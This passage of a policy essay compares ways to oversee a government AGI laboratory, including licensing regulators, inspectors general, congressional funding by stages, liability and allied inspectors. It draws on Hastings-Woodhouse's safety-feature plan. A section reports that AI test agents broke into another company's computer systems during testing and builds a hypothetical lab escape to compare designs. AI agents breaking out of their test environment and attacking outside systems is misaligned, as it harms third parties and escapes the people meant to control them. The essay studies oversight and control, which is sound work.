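| Allied or international inspectors | Inspectors whom the host admits | Nobody on the team | The host government | Member governments |

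**An internal authority** can act fastest because its inspectors already have clearances and know the work. Britain's Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the Ministry of Defence, can ground aircraft. American inspectors may now have less job security. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the language in *Slaughter* was broad enough to threaten the protections of ordinary federal staff. The Court has not decided that question. If it agreed with her reading, an inspector could be fired for refusing to lift an order to stop work.

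**An advisory board** depends on publicity, and much of an AGI project would be secret. The Safety Board could publish its dispute with the Energy Department, but a board that could send only classified letters would lose most of its influence.

**A licensing regulator** has the strongest formal powers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the obvious model. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had defended the agency's independence. According to ProPublica, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. More than 400 people had left the agency since Trump took office, and it hired nearly 60 in his first year, down from nearly 350 the year before.

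The White House also changed how the NRC works. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), an order of May 2025 gave the agency at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 to decide on licence renewals, and limited the fees it could collect if it missed the deadline. The NRC is merging its licensing and inspection teams. Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency* (2026) reported an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 per cent but keep the inspectors based permanently at each plant.

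In June 2026 the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires faster licensing, as Acharya (2026) reported in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*. That argument is reasonable, and none of this proves that the NRC has licensed an unsafe reactor. But the pressure came through staffing, deadlines and a dismissal, which a president can use without overruling any safety decision. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics say *Slaughter* could expose the agency to more of this pressure.

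An AGI regulator might be easier to pressure than the NRC, which licenses dozens of privately owned reactors, because it would have one main licensee, the President's own project.

**Inspectors general** are auditors inside federal departments. They can demand records, issue subpoenas and hear from whistleblowers, but they cannot order a department to do anything. The heads of some departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, can block an inquiry on national security grounds, though they must tell Congress.

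A president can remove inspectors general after giving Congress notice and reasons. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued. In March 2026 the inspector general for Homeland Security complained that the department was obstructing his office's work. An inspector general for a classified AGI project would have even fewer outsiders to complain to.

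**A congressional body** would be harder for a president to capture. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress technical advice until Congress stopped funding it in 1995, and GAO now does some of the same work. GAO can sue an agency for records, but not for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence, a designation that might cover an AGI project.

Congress's main power over the laboratory is its control of funding. It could pay for one stage of training at a time, so that the project would need a new vote before the next stage. Federal officials who knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided commit a crime, though apparently no one has ever been convicted of it. Funding by stages would not conflict with *Bowsher*, because Congress would be passing a law rather than giving orders through its auditors. It would fail if Congress wanted AGI enough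 to fund the next stage regardless of safety, as it kept funding the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act.

**A private laboratory with liability** can be sued by people it injures, and its shareholders can sue its directors. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's shareholders accused its directors of failing to oversee safety. The directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. But such a suit comes after the disaster and concerns the company's losses more than the victims'.

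The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a version of this design in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would build AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the companies. Corporate governance would be stricter than usual, and countries could add international agreements.

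Bostrom's model is more convincing as a way to share the gains from AGI than as a way to enforce safety. Shareholders could sue over bad governance, and American courts could order compensation if the government seized the company, though they might not prevent the seizure. The safety rules would still depend on the host government's regulators, and therefore on the President if the company were American. Foreign shareholders might make it more embarrassing for him to waive the rules, but they would also profit from a faster launch.

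**Allied inspectors** have a precedent in the wartime bomb project. In 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec that neither country would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. In July 1945 Britain consented to the bomb's use against Japan. Congress, which did not know about the agreement, cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. An ally's right to object to an AGI project would need to be in a treaty or statute to last longer.

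International inspectors would also struggle to tell permitted computations from forbidden ones. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while the two kinds of computation leave no physical trace that distinguishes them. She suggests building controls into the chips and cites an estimate that a prototype would take about 18 months of intensive work.

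### Who would enforce the seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse's report is the most detailed plan for making a government AGI project safer. She takes no position on whether the United States should have such a project.

| Feature | What it requires | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report at set intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and when a model shows listed abilities | Project leaders, unless Congress gives outsiders a role |
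| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a run; longer pauses need more senior approval | Managers, then the board |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts vote on whether the project may proceed | The board, whose members the President could dismiss |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general checks compliance, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Nobody could force the project to act on the findings |
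| Geopolitics division | A separate office tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises | The President |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with treaties | Congress, through funding |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how much authority and speed it gives AI systems doing research | The board |

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan relies mainly on the board. He wants an Act of Congress to make the board's decisions binding, and models its membership on the Safety Board and the NRC. Before the project trained a model, refined it, used it internally or gave it new permissions, technical staff would have to present a safety case to the board, and a supermajority would have to accept it.

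She published the report nine months before *Slaughter*. The President could now dismiss the board's members, so the supermajority rule matters more than it did then. The rule would protect the public only if the supermajority were calculated from all the board's seats, including vacant ones.

She also concedes that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses will probably be needed. The board might therefore have to refuse approval early and repeatedly, which would bring it into conflict with the President much sooner than a regulator that usually approves what it reviews.

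The pause protocol depends less on who appoints whom. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows it from Toyota, where any production-line worker can pull a cord to stop the line. In her version, an engineer who sees an imminent danger asks one designated colleague to halt the run, then has perhaps an hour to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse this power. Staff could instead request a pause that the audit or risk team must review quickly, but she doubts this would always be fast enough.

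### When test agents escape

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

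Suppose the same thing happens at a federal AGI laboratory. An engineer notices on the first day that agents have reached a company's computers. The project's head believes China is close behind, so he wants to fix the test network and keep training. In the table, the middle column assumes the overseer learns of the escape promptly, and the last column assumes the President then sides with the project's head.

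| Design | The first week | If the President backs the project's head |
|---|---|---|
| Internal authority | Its head stops the run the same day | The department lifts the stop, perhaps in secret |
| Advisory board | Training continues while the board drafts its advice | The department rejects the advice |
| Licensing regulator | It suspends the licence, and training stops | He dismisses members; under the four-of-five-seats rule, training waits for the Senate |
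| Inspector general | Training continues while investigators collect evidence | The department may block the inquiry |
| Congressional body | Training continues, but committees learn of the escape | Training continues until the money for that stage runs out |
| State regulator | The state orders a stop and can ask a judge to enforce it | He uses an exemption or claims that the case would expose state secrets |
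| Private laboratory with liability | The directors decide, and the company whose systems were attacked can sue | A federal order may protect the laboratory from liability |
| Allied or international inspectors | Training continues, but allied governments learn of the escape | Allies can protest or withhold equipment |

Three of the eight designs stop the training run in the first week, and a private company's directors might too. If the President wants training to continue, only a licensing board with the seat-counting rule and a state with a strong waiver have a good chance of delaying it for long. Funding by stages would help if Congress were willing to keep withholding the money.

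The assumption of prompt discovery is optimistic. In the July breach, the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew that its agents were responsible. If the laboratory were secret, a victim might detect the intrusion but never learn its source. The law could reduce this problem by requiring the laboratory to report any escape within hours to several bodies, including one that belongs to Congress. If only the project's head received the report, the other arrangements could not take effect.

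Giving an engineer the power to stop the training run would improve every row of the table, because training would already have halted by the time anyone disagreed. Someone would then have to approve the restart, which puts a weak overseer in a better position than having to interrupt a running project. The project's head could still threaten the engineer's clearance, so she would need legal protection that does not depend on him.

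A president could also order the project to ignore the board. Congress could make this harder by forbidding the use of federal money for a run that lacks approval. Officials and contractors who went ahead without it would then know they were breaking the law, but it might still be hard to get a classified dispute before a judge.

### Britain and China

Britain has fewer constitutional obstacles. Parliament can protect a regulator's members from removal and can make the Crown liable to prosecution. An outside regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, already licenses the main sites of AWE, the company that makes Britain's warheads. In 2018, when private firms still managed AWE, the regulator prosecuted it over an electrical incident that nearly injured a worker, and a judge fined the company £1 million. The Ministry of Defence took direct control of AWE in 2021, and the sites still need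 licences.

Ministers can generally direct the nuclear regulator on policy but not on a particular case, except for national security. The regulator licenses the sites, while the ministry oversees warhead design. A British AGI laboratory would need a licence that covered the model as well as the building. The laboratory should also be a company, not part of a department, unless Parliament removed Crown immunity. If the test agents escaped, the regulator could stop the run and prosecute the company, but a government with a majority could later change the law.

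In China, the Party leadership could send inspectors of ministerial rank to a state laboratory and have its head dismissed. If the leadership wanted to stop a run, this might be the fastest way. If it sided with the laboratory, neither a court nor a provincial regulator could realistically keep the run on hold. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that developers do not offer to the public, so they would not cover a secret project's test agents.

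### Would a strong regulator lose the race?

A regulator that can stop training will sometimes delay the project while a rival continues. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan has at least four checkpoints for each model. If each review took two weeks and all work stopped in the meantime, the reviews would delay each model by at least eight weeks. Reviewers who worked inside the laboratory and started before each stage ended could avoid most of that delay.

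Recent changes at the NRC offer some support for this. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*, Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee that oversees the agency, said it had renewed a reactor's licence in nearly half the usual time and at nearly half the usual cost. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* that the agency could meet its faster targets because it was handling roughly one application at a time. An AGI regulator might also review one large model at a time. But the NRC is reviewing familiar reactors in these cases, and nobody has comparable experience with AGI.

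The race may also be less close than the project's leaders believe. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had overestimated German progress, and Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the mistake led them to accept more risk. She would keep the office that tracks rivals separate from the teams building AGI, so that it has less reason to exaggerate rivals' progress. The regulator should see that office's evidence too, because otherwise it cannot judge a claim that there is no time for a test.

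The hardest case is one where the danger is real and a rival is close. A safety regulator has no special skill in weighing the two, and after *Slaughter* an American president can probably overrule it eventually. Congress could still require him to do so openly. A rule modelled on the presidential exemption in the hazardous-waste law could let him lift a regulator's stop order for 30 days by signing an order that gave his reasons and went to Congress at once. Congress would then have a month to cut off funding.
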